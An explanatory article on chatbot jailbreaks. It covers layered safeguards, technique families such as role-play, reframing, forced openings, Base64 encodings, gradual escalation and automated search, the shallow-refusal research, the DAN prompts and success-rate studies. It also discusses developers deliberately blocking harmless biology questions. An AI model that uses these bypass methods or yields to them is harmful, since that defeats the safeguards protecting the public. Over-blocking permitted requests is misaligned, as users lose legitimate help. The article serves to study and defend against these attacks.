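# Jailbreaking chatbots: how users get past safeguards and how developers respond

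## What is a jailbreak, and which safeguards does it get past?

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI chatbot so that it does something its developer built it to refuse. It requires no special software or access to the developer's computers, only text typed into the ordinary chat box. The companies behind the best-known chatbots, including OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini), rely on safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, but outsiders keep finding ways past them. Developers respond to some of these findings with a fix within days and never reply to others. This is partly for technical reasons, as the safeguards come in several layers and a hole in one of them differs from a bug in ordinary software.

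The word "jailbreak" is older than chatbots. It may come from Unix, where a "jail" is a restricted part of the file system that a program is not supposed to leave. It became popular with the iPhone, whose owners altered the phone's software to install programs Apple had not approved. PlayStation owners did much the same to run homemade games, and in 2011 Sony sued the programmer George Hotz for jailbreaking the PlayStation 3. These users removed a limit that the maker had built in, whereas a chatbot user only gets around it. Nothing changes on the company's servers, so the next user gets the same chatbot, but anyone who has the text of the prompt can try it again.

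### What happens to a request

One request that the large developers forbid is for ransomware, a program that encrypts other people's files so that the attacker can demand money for the key.

Before the request reaches the model, the company's software places it after a block of standing instructions called the system prompt, which sets the chatbot's tone, describes its tools and states some of its limits. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) recorded on his weblog that the system prompt for Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, included instructions to refuse gambling tasks and to ask the user before completing a purchase. The model receives these plain-English rules in the same stream of text as the user's message, and it follows them only to the extent that it was trained to prioritize them.

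The model then processes the whole text. Its developer has trained it on examples of requests to decline, so it normally refuses the ransomware request at this stage. Developers also train models against jailbreaks directly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, describes automated attackers that generate jailbreak attempts, some of which become training material. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the new model refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cyberattack jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor.

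Safety classifiers are smaller AI systems, separate from the model, that check requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that when a classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026, the user gets a notice and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. The classifiers that Anthropic published in 2025 can also stop an answer partway through, because they score the text after every token (a word or a piece of one). Anthropic reports that this first generation reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% on an unguarded model to 4.4%.

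Some misuse becomes apparent only afterwards, because a user can split a harmful job into steps that each look innocent and spread them over several sessions or accounts. The Astra system card lists this pattern among the anticipated threats. Developers therefore also review past activity and ban accounts, and OpenAI applies stricter refusal rules to accounts it judges to be higher risk. For biological weapons, the company is less worried about any single answer that gets past its safeguards. It hypothesizes that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, which refusals, blocks and bans make slow and difficult to get.

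Developers also control who can use each version of a model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so a request that Fable 5 blocks may go through on Mythos 5. At launch, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work.

### Where a jailbreak acts

OpenAI's system card defines jailbreaks as adversarial prompts that get around a model's refusal training. Anthropic defines them more broadly, as unusual ways of prompting a model to bypass any of its safeguards. The broader definition better fits a chatbot in use, because the public never uses the model without its surrounding safeguards. OpenAI notes that its own jailbreak tests run without the classifiers that protect the released product, so they measure only one layer of protection.

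A prompt that gets past the model's refusal may still be stopped by a classifier. Suppose the user wraps the ransomware request in a long text that leads the model to comply. The input classifier is a separate system trained only to sort harmful requests from harmless ones, so wording that works on the model may not work on it. If the wording does work, the output classifier still checks the answer, which is ransomware code however the request was worded. The attacker needs a prompt that the model complies with and an answer that is useful without looking harmful. This is harder, but Anthropic concedes that users can sometimes trick the classifiers too.

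How much protection a second layer adds depends on whether it fails on the same prompts as the first. If one attack in ten gets past the model, one in ten gets past the classifier, and the two failures are unrelated, one in a hundred gets past both. If the same prompts get past both, the classifier adds nothing and the rate stays at one in ten. OpenAI therefore trains its model's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers, so that the two are less likely to fail on the same prompts.

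There has already been a public dispute over whether getting past one layer of safeguards, rather than all of them, counts as a jailbreak. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots that appeared to show Fable 5 giving useful information on explosives, chemistry and cybersecurity. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this did not demonstrate a jailbreak of its safety systems, because a true jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with high-risk activities such as developing bioweapons. This test is stricter than the company's published definition, which counts safety training among the safeguards and includes jailbreaks that unblock only minor misbehaviour. If the screenshots were genuine, the hacker had probably got past one layer, so both sides were partly right.

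All of this assumes the developer runs the model. Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up the model, and anyone who downloads them can remove the refusals and run the model without classifiers. This takes no clever prompting, and the developer can't fix the downloaded copies.

### Prompt injection and leaked system prompts

Willison, who popularised the term "prompt injection" in 2022, has objected for years to its common use as a synonym for "jailbreak". In *Prompt injection*, a running series of posts, Willison (2025) reserves the term for attacks on applications that combine a developer's trusted text with text from somebody else. His standard example is an assistant that handles a user's email. A stranger sends a message that contains an instruction to forward private documents, and the assistant, which reads the message to summarise it, follows the instruction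 as if the user had given it. The user is the victim of this attack, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker and the target is the developer's rules.

Jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap. Some of a chatbot's limits exist only in its system prompt, so a user who overrides that prompt is both injecting instructions and jailbreaking. The US standards agency NIST classifies jailbreaking as "direct" prompt injection, which Willison considers a mistake. OpenAI also uses "direct" for a user who tries to override higher-priority instructions, and "indirect" for malicious instructions in third-party content. On its indirect tests, resistance rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. It is clearest to use "prompt injection" only for the indirect case, where the instructions arrive in material that the model reads on the user's behalf.

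In March 2024 Willison also thought prompt injection by far the more serious of the two, since the usual damage from a jailbreak was an embarrassing screenshot. His view of jailbreaks has dated. OpenAI now rates Astra as able, with the right tools and access, to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Criminals have noticed as well: Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, report that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks. (Rich Barton-Cooper works at MATS, a research programme, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers.)

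Users can also get a chatbot to repeat its system prompt. The hacker who posted the Fable 5 screenshots also released an alleged copy of that model's prompt. Leaking these instructions may embarrass a company that keeps them secret, but it doesn't give anyone a forbidden capability. Anthropic doesn't try to prevent such leaks and publishes its system prompts itself.

### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

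Jailbreaks differ greatly in how much they unlock. For example, a publisher might run a chatbot about its detective novels and design it never to reveal the murderer. As a precaution, the publisher also blocks every question about a final chapter, including harmless ones. If a reader finds a phrasing that makes the chatbot state how many pages the last chapter has, that is a minor jailbreak, because it gets past a safeguard but reveals no secret. A phrasing that reveals the murderer in one novel but fails on all the others is a narrow jailbreak. A universal jailbreak would be a single phrasing that works across the whole catalogue, for murderers, motives and twists.

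The publisher's extra caution corresponds to what Anthropic calls a safety margin. The company sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. A jailbreak is minor if it only gets requests within this margin past the classifiers. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It went further in biology, blocking almost all questions at launch, even though it knew this would produce many false positives (harmless requests blocked by mistake).

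In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. In its first statement, which Willison quotes, Anthropic called it a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". By the end of the month, the company was calling every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then minor. A jailbreak can be both narrow and minor, since the first term describes its breadth and the second its harm. Both labels are Anthropic's judgement of its own product.

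There is no agreed standard for how broadly a jailbreak must work to count as universal. In a two-month test of its early classifiers, Anthropic required a jailbreak to get detailed answers to all of ten forbidden questions. None of the 183 active participants managed this, despite an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attempts and a reward of up to $15,000. Willison was disappointed by the rule, because a technique that worked on only some of the questions would also have exposed a worrying gap. Barton-Cooper and Gleave use a looser definition, under which a technique must work consistently across a wide variety of harmful requests. They cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, made by combining simple, publicly available techniques.

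SC Media reports that a public bug bounty for Fable 5, which paid outsiders for reporting flaws, drew about 100,000 attempts. They produced two jailbreaks specific to one task and no universal one. This is decent evidence that universal jailbreaks of that model were hard to find, though the count of zero also depends on what the company counted as universal. Anthropic thinks somebody will probably find one eventually, and that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrower ones.

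### How software companies deal with a flaw

Ordinary software has an established process for handling security holes found by outsiders, called coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the maker privately and keeps quiet for an agreed period, the embargo, which is traditionally a few months. The maker uses that time to write and release a fix, and then the details become public. When a flaw affects several companies' products, a go-between can help. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center in the United States, which has taken reports since 1988, coordinated fixes among the affected companies and published advisories afterwards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave stress that no single company can suppress a finding indefinitely under this arrangement, which they describe as a compromise reached after a long struggle between researchers and vendors.

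Each confirmed flaw can also get an entry in CVE, a public catalogue, and a severity score under CVSS, a common scoring system, so that system administrators know what to fix first. techUK (2025), a British trade association, calls the process reasonably successful for software but expects it to fail for AI.

A software flaw usually has a definite cause in the code, and once programmers remove it, the attack stops working on every machine that installs the update. Log4Shell, a flaw that was disclosed in December 2021, was in a widely used piece of logging software that treated certain text in a log entry as an instruction to fetch and run code. Programmers could identify the feature responsible and remove it, though software repairs do not always go so smoothly.

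A jailbreak exploits behaviour that a model learned from examples, rather than a mistake in a line of code. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says that because data shapes these models rather than a programmer's logic, their flaws are often harder to identify precisely, yet can be easy to exploit. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini, whom Willison quotes, says there are endless ways to ask the same question. A developer can block one phrasing and leave similar ones open. Carlini compares this to a similar but simpler problem in image recognition, on which researchers wrote more than 9,000 papers in ten years and made very little progress.

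So a developer who fixes a jailbreak makes it less likely to work. After the Amazon finding, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but produces more false positives in routine programming work. Willison argues, about prompt injection, that 99% is a failing grade in security because a determined attacker will find the remaining 1%. That standard may be too strict for jailbreaks if OpenAI is right that serious misuse takes many successful answers.

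Google has said that fixing problems such as jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, and gives this as a reason for not running a disclosure programme for jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, writing that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples.

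## Why can a safety-trained chatbot be talked out of its rules?

Developers first train a chatbot's model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and to decline certain requests. This later training makes the model unlikely to write out what it learned about ransomware, for example, but doesn't remove that knowledge. A jailbreak is a prompt that makes the model likely to write it out again.

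### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

The usual explanation comes from Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt's *Jailbroken* (2023). They proposed two causes, designed attacks based on each, and tested 30 methods on models including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. Both models are long out of date, but researchers still sort jailbreaks by these causes.

Competing objectives means that the training to be helpful conflicts with the training to refuse. An attacker might tell the model to open its answer with a cheerful sentence agreeing to help. The instruction looks harmless, and training has penalised the model for refusing harmless instructions, so the model writes the sentence. In ordinary text a refusal almost never follows such an opening, so pretraining favours continuing with the answer. GPT-4 complied with 22% of a set of 32 harmful requests under this attack, but only 6% when a plain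 greeting replaced the agreeable opening. It complied with 25% when the prompt forbade common refusal phrases, and with none when those rules were reversed.

Mismatched generalisation means that the model can handle kinds of input that its safety training never covered. Pretraining text is vast and varied, while the examples of requests to refuse are far fewer and mostly in ordinary prose. Wei and colleagues wrote their requests in Base64, a standard encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 had learned Base64 during pretraining, and it complied with 34% of the requests when both question and answer were in Base64. The attack failed on the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly couldn't make sense of the input.

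None of these tricks was very reliable alone, but combining several made GPT-4 comply with 94% of the requests and Claude with 81%. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play, and every role-play attack on it failed. Claude even refused a harmless request in the same format. Yet at least one of the other attacks worked for each of the 32 requests.

Wei and colleagues couldn't inspect how either company had trained its model, so their evidence is indirect. Attacks built on the two causes worked, and they worked less well without the element thought to make them effective. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalisation again by combining techniques that a model's defences can stop individually, and reports evidence supporting the explanation.

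### Refusals that are only a few words deep

The first sentence of an answer matters so much partly because a model can look safe after learning little more than how to begin. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that the safety-trained model Llama-2-7B-Chat opened its answers to harmful requests with one of two stock phrases 96.1% of the time. They then took the version of Llama-2 without safety training and began its answers for it with a refusal phrase. Its rate of harmful answers dropped from 68.6% to 2.1%. For Gemma, a small Google model, the rate dropped from 85.4% to 1.0%.

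To find out whether safety training really takes this shortcut, the researchers fed harmful answers through each model and measured how much the training had changed its predictions at each position. For a request $x$ and an answer $y$, the change at position $k$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$D_k = \sum_v \pi_{\text{safe}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\log \frac{\pi_{\text{safe}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

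where $v$ runs over all possible next tokens, $y_{<k}$ is the part of the answer before position $k$, and the two $\pi$ are the probabilities given by the model with and without safety training. If training changed nothing at a position, $D_k$ is zero there. It was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. Once a harmful answer is under way, then, the safety-trained model continues it much as the untrained one would. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first tokens of a harmful answer themselves, the success rate climbed from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more.

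Safety training gives a model almost no practice at stopping once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example answers for training don't write ones that give half of a harmful recipe and then decline. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores the model's own answers, and a model that already opens with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening to recover from.

Qi and colleagues therefore trained models on answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, which made the models more robust against several common attacks. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) gets a similar effect by training in stages. Averaged over three models, its method suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method between positions 20 and 100 of the answer. Shallow refusal therefore seems to result from particular training methods rather than being an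 unavoidable feature of language models. It is less clear how shallow refusals are in today's leading models, since Qi and colleagues worked with small open models that are now old.

Other researchers have looked for the mechanism inside models. A model's internal state at any point is a long list of numbers. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes work by Arditi and colleagues, who subtracted the average state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones and called the result the refusal direction. In 13 open-weight chat models, adding this direction to the state made the model refuse harmless requests. Removing it made the model comply with harmful ones while keeping its general abilities. If refusal depends on a single direction, it isn't surprising that unusual prompts can disrupt it.

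A safety-trained chatbot sometimes has the information to recognise that its answer is harmful, but that information doesn't shape what it writes. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes an experiment that inserted, partway through an answer, the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. The model's internal state at that marker distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones, more clearly the later the marker was inserted. The signal was much weaker at the ordinary words of the answer. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) traces one type of jailbreak, which exploits the model's tendency to continue a text already begun, to a small group of attention heads (components that move information between tokens) in the middle and later layers.

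A response's first words don't always show whether the model will comply, though. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a case where the model first refuses, then answers anyway in the voice of a second persona. A method that measures refusal by the first token misses the answer that follows.

### The main families of jailbreak

Most known techniques belong to a handful of families, and most of these rely on one of the weaknesses above.

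| Family | What the attacker does | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Role-play | Asks for an answer from a character who has different rules | Competing objectives: staying in character is also following instructions |
| Reframing | Presents the request as research, fiction or safety work | Competing objectives: the same request often has honest uses |
| Steering the opening | Gets the answer to begin as if the model had agreed | Competing objectives and shallow refusal |
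| Unusual encodings | Uses a cipher, a rare language or an odd format | Mismatched generalisation |
| Gradual escalation | Starts with harmless questions and moves a little further each turn | Probably competing objectives: each reply becomes part of the text to continue |
| Splitting | Asks for harmless-looking parts and assembles them afterwards | No single request looks harmful enough to refuse |
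| Automated search | Runs a program that varies a prompt until one version works | Whichever weakness the target has |

Real attacks combine the families. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) uses 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers who were attacking deployed safeguards. Nineteen use ciphers to disguise both the request and the answer, which can also hide the text from the classifiers. Wei and colleagues foresaw this in 2023, arguing that a filter less capable than the model it protects will miss whatever only the model can read. They called for "safety-capability parity".

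Reframing is hard to guard against because the stated purpose may be real. A company that trains its staff to spot fraud may need a sample phishing email, and the chatbot can't check who is asking. In an experiment reported in *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), GPT-5.2 refused to write a phishing email, then wrote it one turn later after the attacker recast the request as a training exercise. Better recognition of harm wouldn't entirely solve this, because the email is the same whether it is used for training or fraud.

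Automated search is one way to find jailbreaks. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Chance can also help an attacker. A chatbot usually picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one try and an answer on the next. Qi and colleagues connect this to shallow refusal, in which only the opening of the reply prevents a harmful answer, so randomly picking a different opening may be enough to get one.

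### How hard is it to jailbreak a leading model?

The longest public record comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The jailbreaks produced answers nearly as accurate as those of an equally capable model without safeguards. However, the effort needed to break a model had risen steeply. In two biological misuse tests, on models released six months apart, an expert broke the earlier model in 10 minutes with a publicly known technique but needed more than seven hours and a new technique to break the later one.

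That improvement was uneven. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, institute researcher Davies (2025) describes a model that took about five hours to break on biology and about 10 minutes on other harmful topics. Across companies, the time for recent models ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours. This is why a company can accurately report strong safeguards on the same day that somebody posts a genuine, embarrassing screenshot of the same model.

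In data from a public attack competition, more capable models were not much harder to break. Scores on a science benchmark accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness. Davies attributes most of the progress to deliberate investment, such as separate classifiers and targeted training.

Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that in 2026 the institute found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied for the test. Developing it took six hours of expert work, according to the news article *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*. The institute also found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of pre-launch testing of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship of July 2026, some within hours, according to the security vendor Penligent's summary of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6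 System Card* (2026). These jailbreaks kept working during long tasks in which the model used tools to find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI reproduced the attacks and added mitigations, but the institute expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

FAR.AI used a less resource-intensive approach in the research behind the "tens to hundreds" of universal jailbreaks that Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) broke known techniques into 67 building blocks, most of them adapted from public sources. These combine into more than 100 million possible attacks. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester built another 500 by hand. The team scored the attacks on 360 harmful requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyber. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak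 if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

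More than three quarters of the expert's combinations worked on Grok 4.5, even though nobody had tuned them to that model. They mostly exploited the same weaknesses as the random search but succeeded more often. Grok 4.5 wasn't reliably safer than Grok 4.3. It had none of the biological jailbreaks that the expert's set had found in the older version, but it had as many or more in every other domain.

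In July 2026, Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reported that researchers at the networking company had got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by steering the conversation gradually. The article's headline adds that success rates reached 88%. That figure probably refers to harmful requests of many kinds, including hate speech and profanity, rather than to biological weapons specifically, because it matches the top result in a broader Cisco study published earlier, *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026). In that study, attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded 88.3% of the time with its reasoning mode off. With reasoning on, so that the model worked through a problem before answering, the rate was 43.5%.

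The Cisco study compared single prompts with conversations in which the attacker can adapt. Against GPT-5.4, 2.7% of single prompts and 24.7% of multi-turn attacks succeeded. Against Gemini 3 Pro, the rates were 18.1% and 73.4%. Multi-turn attacks aren't always more effective, though. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was more vulnerable to single prompts (34.1%) than to multi-turn attacks (7.9%). In Owiredu-Ashley's experiment, three of the four successful attacks worked on the first turn, but this is weak evidence because the experiment included only 15 conversations.

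### Why the success rates can't be compared

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol in mid-July, although the UK institute had found one in every round of testing before the launch on July 9. The model is hard to break with existing techniques, but skilled people with hours to work on it have succeeded. The institute's experts could study the model's responses and invent new attacks, whereas FAR.AI tried a fixed set and left out methods that adapt to the target because they cost too much to run at that scale. By mid-July, OpenAI had also had time to block the attacks that the institute reported.

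Tests also differ in what they target. Cisco tested models without the content filters and custom instructions that come with a finished product. FAR.AI used the companies' interfaces for software developers, which usually include some extra defences.

Studies also differ in what they count as a successful jailbreak. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic answer and did not check whether it was accurate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on a later generation of Anthropic's classifiers, requires an answer to earn at least half the score that an unguarded model gets on the same question. FAR.AI used automated judges, which missed 23.6% of the answers that people had labelled as successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the rest, so its counts are more likely to be too low than too high.

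The number of attempts can matter more than anything else. If a single try works with probability $p$, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. The choice of measure can also change the result greatly. When Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 32 requests, it complied with 22% of them under one simple attack, 94% under the best combination of attacks, and 100% if a request counts whenever at least one attack worked on it.

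Many tests use one AI model to attack another, and the attacking model can distort the measured success rate by refusing to take part. In Owiredu-Ashley's preliminary runs, GPT-4 declined about 85% of requests to write attacks. A specially trained replacement still refused three times, always when the target was Gemini, so Gemini faced fewer attacks and appeared somewhat safer than it was.

### Is full robustness impossible?

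People in the field often say that no chatbot can be fully secure against jailbreaks. This is trivially true in the sense that a language model normally gives every possible next token a probability above zero, so any text would eventually appear with enough tries. But the probability can be so small that no attacker could make enough tries. The claim is also false for a chatbot that refuses everything, since that chatbot is perfectly robust. It is therefore worth testing only for chatbots that stay useful, and against attacks that are practical to carry out.

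Wei and colleagues argue, but do not prove, that jailbreaks "may be inherent to existing safety training methods". The training method behind GPT-4 rewarded good answers but also penalised the model for drifting too far from its pretrained version. The trade-off between safety and everything else was therefore part of the objective, and a bigger model trained the same way would inherit it. Greater scale also gives a model new abilities, each of which safety training has to cover. The argument concerns only one way of training, and Wei and colleagues suggest alternatives, such as building in human values from pretraining onwards. It also applies less to products with several layers of safeguards, as long as the outer layers can read whatever the model can read.

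Splitting a harmful project into separate questions is harder to defend against. If honest users ask the same questions, a safeguard that checks questions one at a time must either let them through or block the honest users too. Training can't remove this tradeoff, which is one reason developers also review past activity.

The rest of the case for impossibility comes from experience. The UK institute has an impressive record, covering every system in its 2025 report and both of the 2026 OpenAI models described above. But its testers are specialists who work with the developers, and we can't tell from the record what they would find after a further hundredfold rise in effort. FAR.AI's two zeros and the Fable 5 bug bounty, which produced no universal jailbreak, set a rough lower limit on the effort an attack takes, but they don't show that jailbreaks can be prevented. Davies thinks the field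 is "a long way from cracking it", because attackers have found more sophisticated methods each time the defences improved.

Safeguards can be useful even if they can be broken. The UK AI Security Institute argues that strong defences on the most capable models delay dangerous abilities from becoming cheap and widely available, which leaves time to prepare. The delay is temporary because the cost of building a model with any given ability has historically fallen quickly. Someone will eventually release such a model with weaker safeguards or publish its weights.

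## Who jailbreaks chatbots, and how does a finding spread?

The first famous jailbreak came from Reddit, about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak* traces it to December 15, 2022, when an r/ChatGPT user posted a guide to making the chatbot play DAN (short for "Do Anything Now"), an imaginary AI without ChatGPT's rules. The prompt was an early example of role-play.

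People wanted very different things from DAN. Digital Trends mentions swearing, negative remarks about other people and malware. CentrumXP, a Polish technology site, mentions violent and sexual content, along with information from after 2021, when ChatGPT's training data ended. Role-play can get a model to write something it would otherwise refuse, but it can't supply facts missing from its training data. A common version of the prompt told ChatGPT to simulate internet access and present unverified information, so users who asked DAN for the news were probably reading made-up answers.

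Users kept revising the DAN prompts as OpenAI tried to block them, and by early 2023 they had reached "DAN 5.0". One variant gave the character points and deducted some for each refusal. CNBC covered the jailbreak on February 6, 2023, and dot.LA's *How Redditors Convinced ChatGPT To Break All Its Rules* described a sizeable fan base on Reddit. The prompts had often stopped working by the time readers tried them. Digital Trends illustrated its explainer with a version that no longer worked, and called the results mixed.

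### A year of public jailbreaks

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts of all kinds that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from Reddit, prompt-sharing websites, public datasets and Discord, a chat platform whose groups are often invitation-only. Based on users' labels, 1,405 of the prompts were jailbreaks.

The researchers sorted the jailbreaks by wording into 131 clusters of near-copies, which they call "communities". About 91% of the clusters contained fewer than nine prompts, and these small clusters averaged two accounts and 42 days in circulation. The eleven larger clusters averaged 24 accounts and 208 days. The original DAN cluster lasted from January 8 to October 11, 2023, and Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's repeated fixes ended it. The true lifespans may be longer, since the collection missed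 the December guide on Reddit.

To find out how well the prompts worked, the team took five from each of the eleven large families and combined them with 390 questions that OpenAI's policies ruled out. They put each combination to the model five times. An answer counted as a success only if it dealt with the actual question, so a general description of the topic was a failure. The results for three versions of GPT-3.5, the model behind the free ChatGPT at the time, were:

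| Version | Questions answered without a jailbreak | With an average jailbreak | With the most effective jailbreak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The high rates in the first column mostly reflect topics such as political lobbying and legal advice, which OpenAI's written rules restricted but the model discussed freely. On lobbying, the March version answered 96.7% of the questions without a jailbreak and only 89.6% with one, because some of the jailbreak prompts themselves triggered refusals. On questions about illegal activity, which are a fairer test, the rate rose from 5.3% without a jailbreak to 51.7% with an average one and 100% with the best one.

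In November 2023 most of the prompts stopped working at once. The updated model refused them even when the attached question was "What is 1 + 1?", so OpenAI had probably added a safeguard that recognised the wording of known jailbreaks. But when the researchers put random typos into a tenth of the words, the best success rate rose from 47.7% to 85.7%. Users could often get a blocked prompt working again by rewording it, which helps explain why versions of DAN multiplied.

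Less popular prompts worked nearly as often as the famous ones. The team also tested 129 prompts from the smaller families, and these succeeded 64.4% of the time on the March version. Three still worked on more than 80% of the questions after the November update. A developer who blocks only widely shared prompts will miss prompts like these.

Publicly shared prompts seem to have become much weaker since 2023. *PromptTrend* (2025) traced 42.9% of first-seen jailbreaks to Discord. Prompts from Discord succeeded 2.8% of the time, those from Reddit 2.1%, and those from the code-sharing site GitHub 1.3%. The models and scoring differ from those of 2023, so the size of the drop is unreliable, though a decline is plausible. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that real jailbreak attempts were not much more complex than ordinary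 conversations, even in dedicated communities, and had not grown more complex over time. Most of what users post online is probably different in kind from the attacks that take the UK AI Security Institute's experts hours to develop.

### Who the finders are

Most people who share a jailbreak do it only once. Shen and colleagues counted 803 accounts that had posted jailbreaks, and 632 of these had posted just one. Only 28 accounts kept posting them for more than 100 days. The most active account belonged to a Discord user who shared 36 prompts over 250 days and quickly adapted them to newer models.

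For *Summon a demon and bind it*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2025) interviewed 28 people who attacked language models. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, while the first DAN prompts were circulating. The researchers approached the most active participants in online discussions and asked each for further names. The interviewees included professors, software engineers, students, an artist, a game designer and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Nearly all were men, partly because only four of the twelve non-male practitioners the team approached agreed to talk.

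Most participants attacked models in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun, and a typical attack took between 15 minutes and an afternoon. Some played games with a fixed goal, such as getting a drug recipe or a recommendation of cannibalism, so the topic of a jailbreak is weak evidence of what its finder intends to do. Many also worried about misuse, and one wanted the public to see how quickly a clever opponent can break down a model's restraints. Status was also a motive. One participant recalled a joke written with ChatGPT that 100,000 people saw. Another hoped the work would lead to a job, saying, "I want somebody to hire me to do this."

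Inie and colleagues conclude that the activity is non-malicious, but they recruited people who published their attacks openly and were willing to discuss them on video, which made this result very likely. The study is therefore good evidence about why people post jailbreaks but weak evidence about why people use them.

Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed ordinary users for *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*. In the summer of 2024, they screened a representative sample of 3,270 UK adults and questioned 906 who used a chatbot at least once a week. About 28% of those who answered the relevant question had tried to get something the chatbot had at first refused. Since 36% of the screened adults were weekly users, that is roughly one UK adult in ten. Women made up 42% of the weekly users but only 26% of those who had tried to get around a refusal.

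This definition of jailbreaking is very broad. It includes anyone who rephrased a question after a refusal, which many of these people presumably wouldn't consider jailbreaking. One respondent explained that the chatbot had misread an innocent request. Entertainment, testing the limits and wanting specific information were about equally common motives, so the playful users that Inie and colleagues met are only some of the people who jailbreak chatbots.

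Jailbreaking a chatbot does not take much expertise. *Summon a demon and bind it* summarises *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), an experiment with 92 participants in which people without technical training jailbroke models. Those who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking higher tended to do better. The models in that experiment are now old, and today's best-defended models would be much harder for a beginner to jailbreak.

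### Objections, fiction and paid work

Some users jailbreak a chatbot because they think it was wrong to refuse. The early Reddit users described by dot.LA were frustrated with ChatGPT's limits in general, and some people who find jailbreaks object on principle to a company deciding what adults may ask. The name "Pliny the Liberator" suggests this attitude. The objection has some merit when a developer knowingly blocks harmless requests, as Anthropic did with most biology questions when it launched Fable 5. It is weaker as a defence of publishing a universal jailbreak, because the same prompt also helps people whose requests the developer had good reason to refuse.

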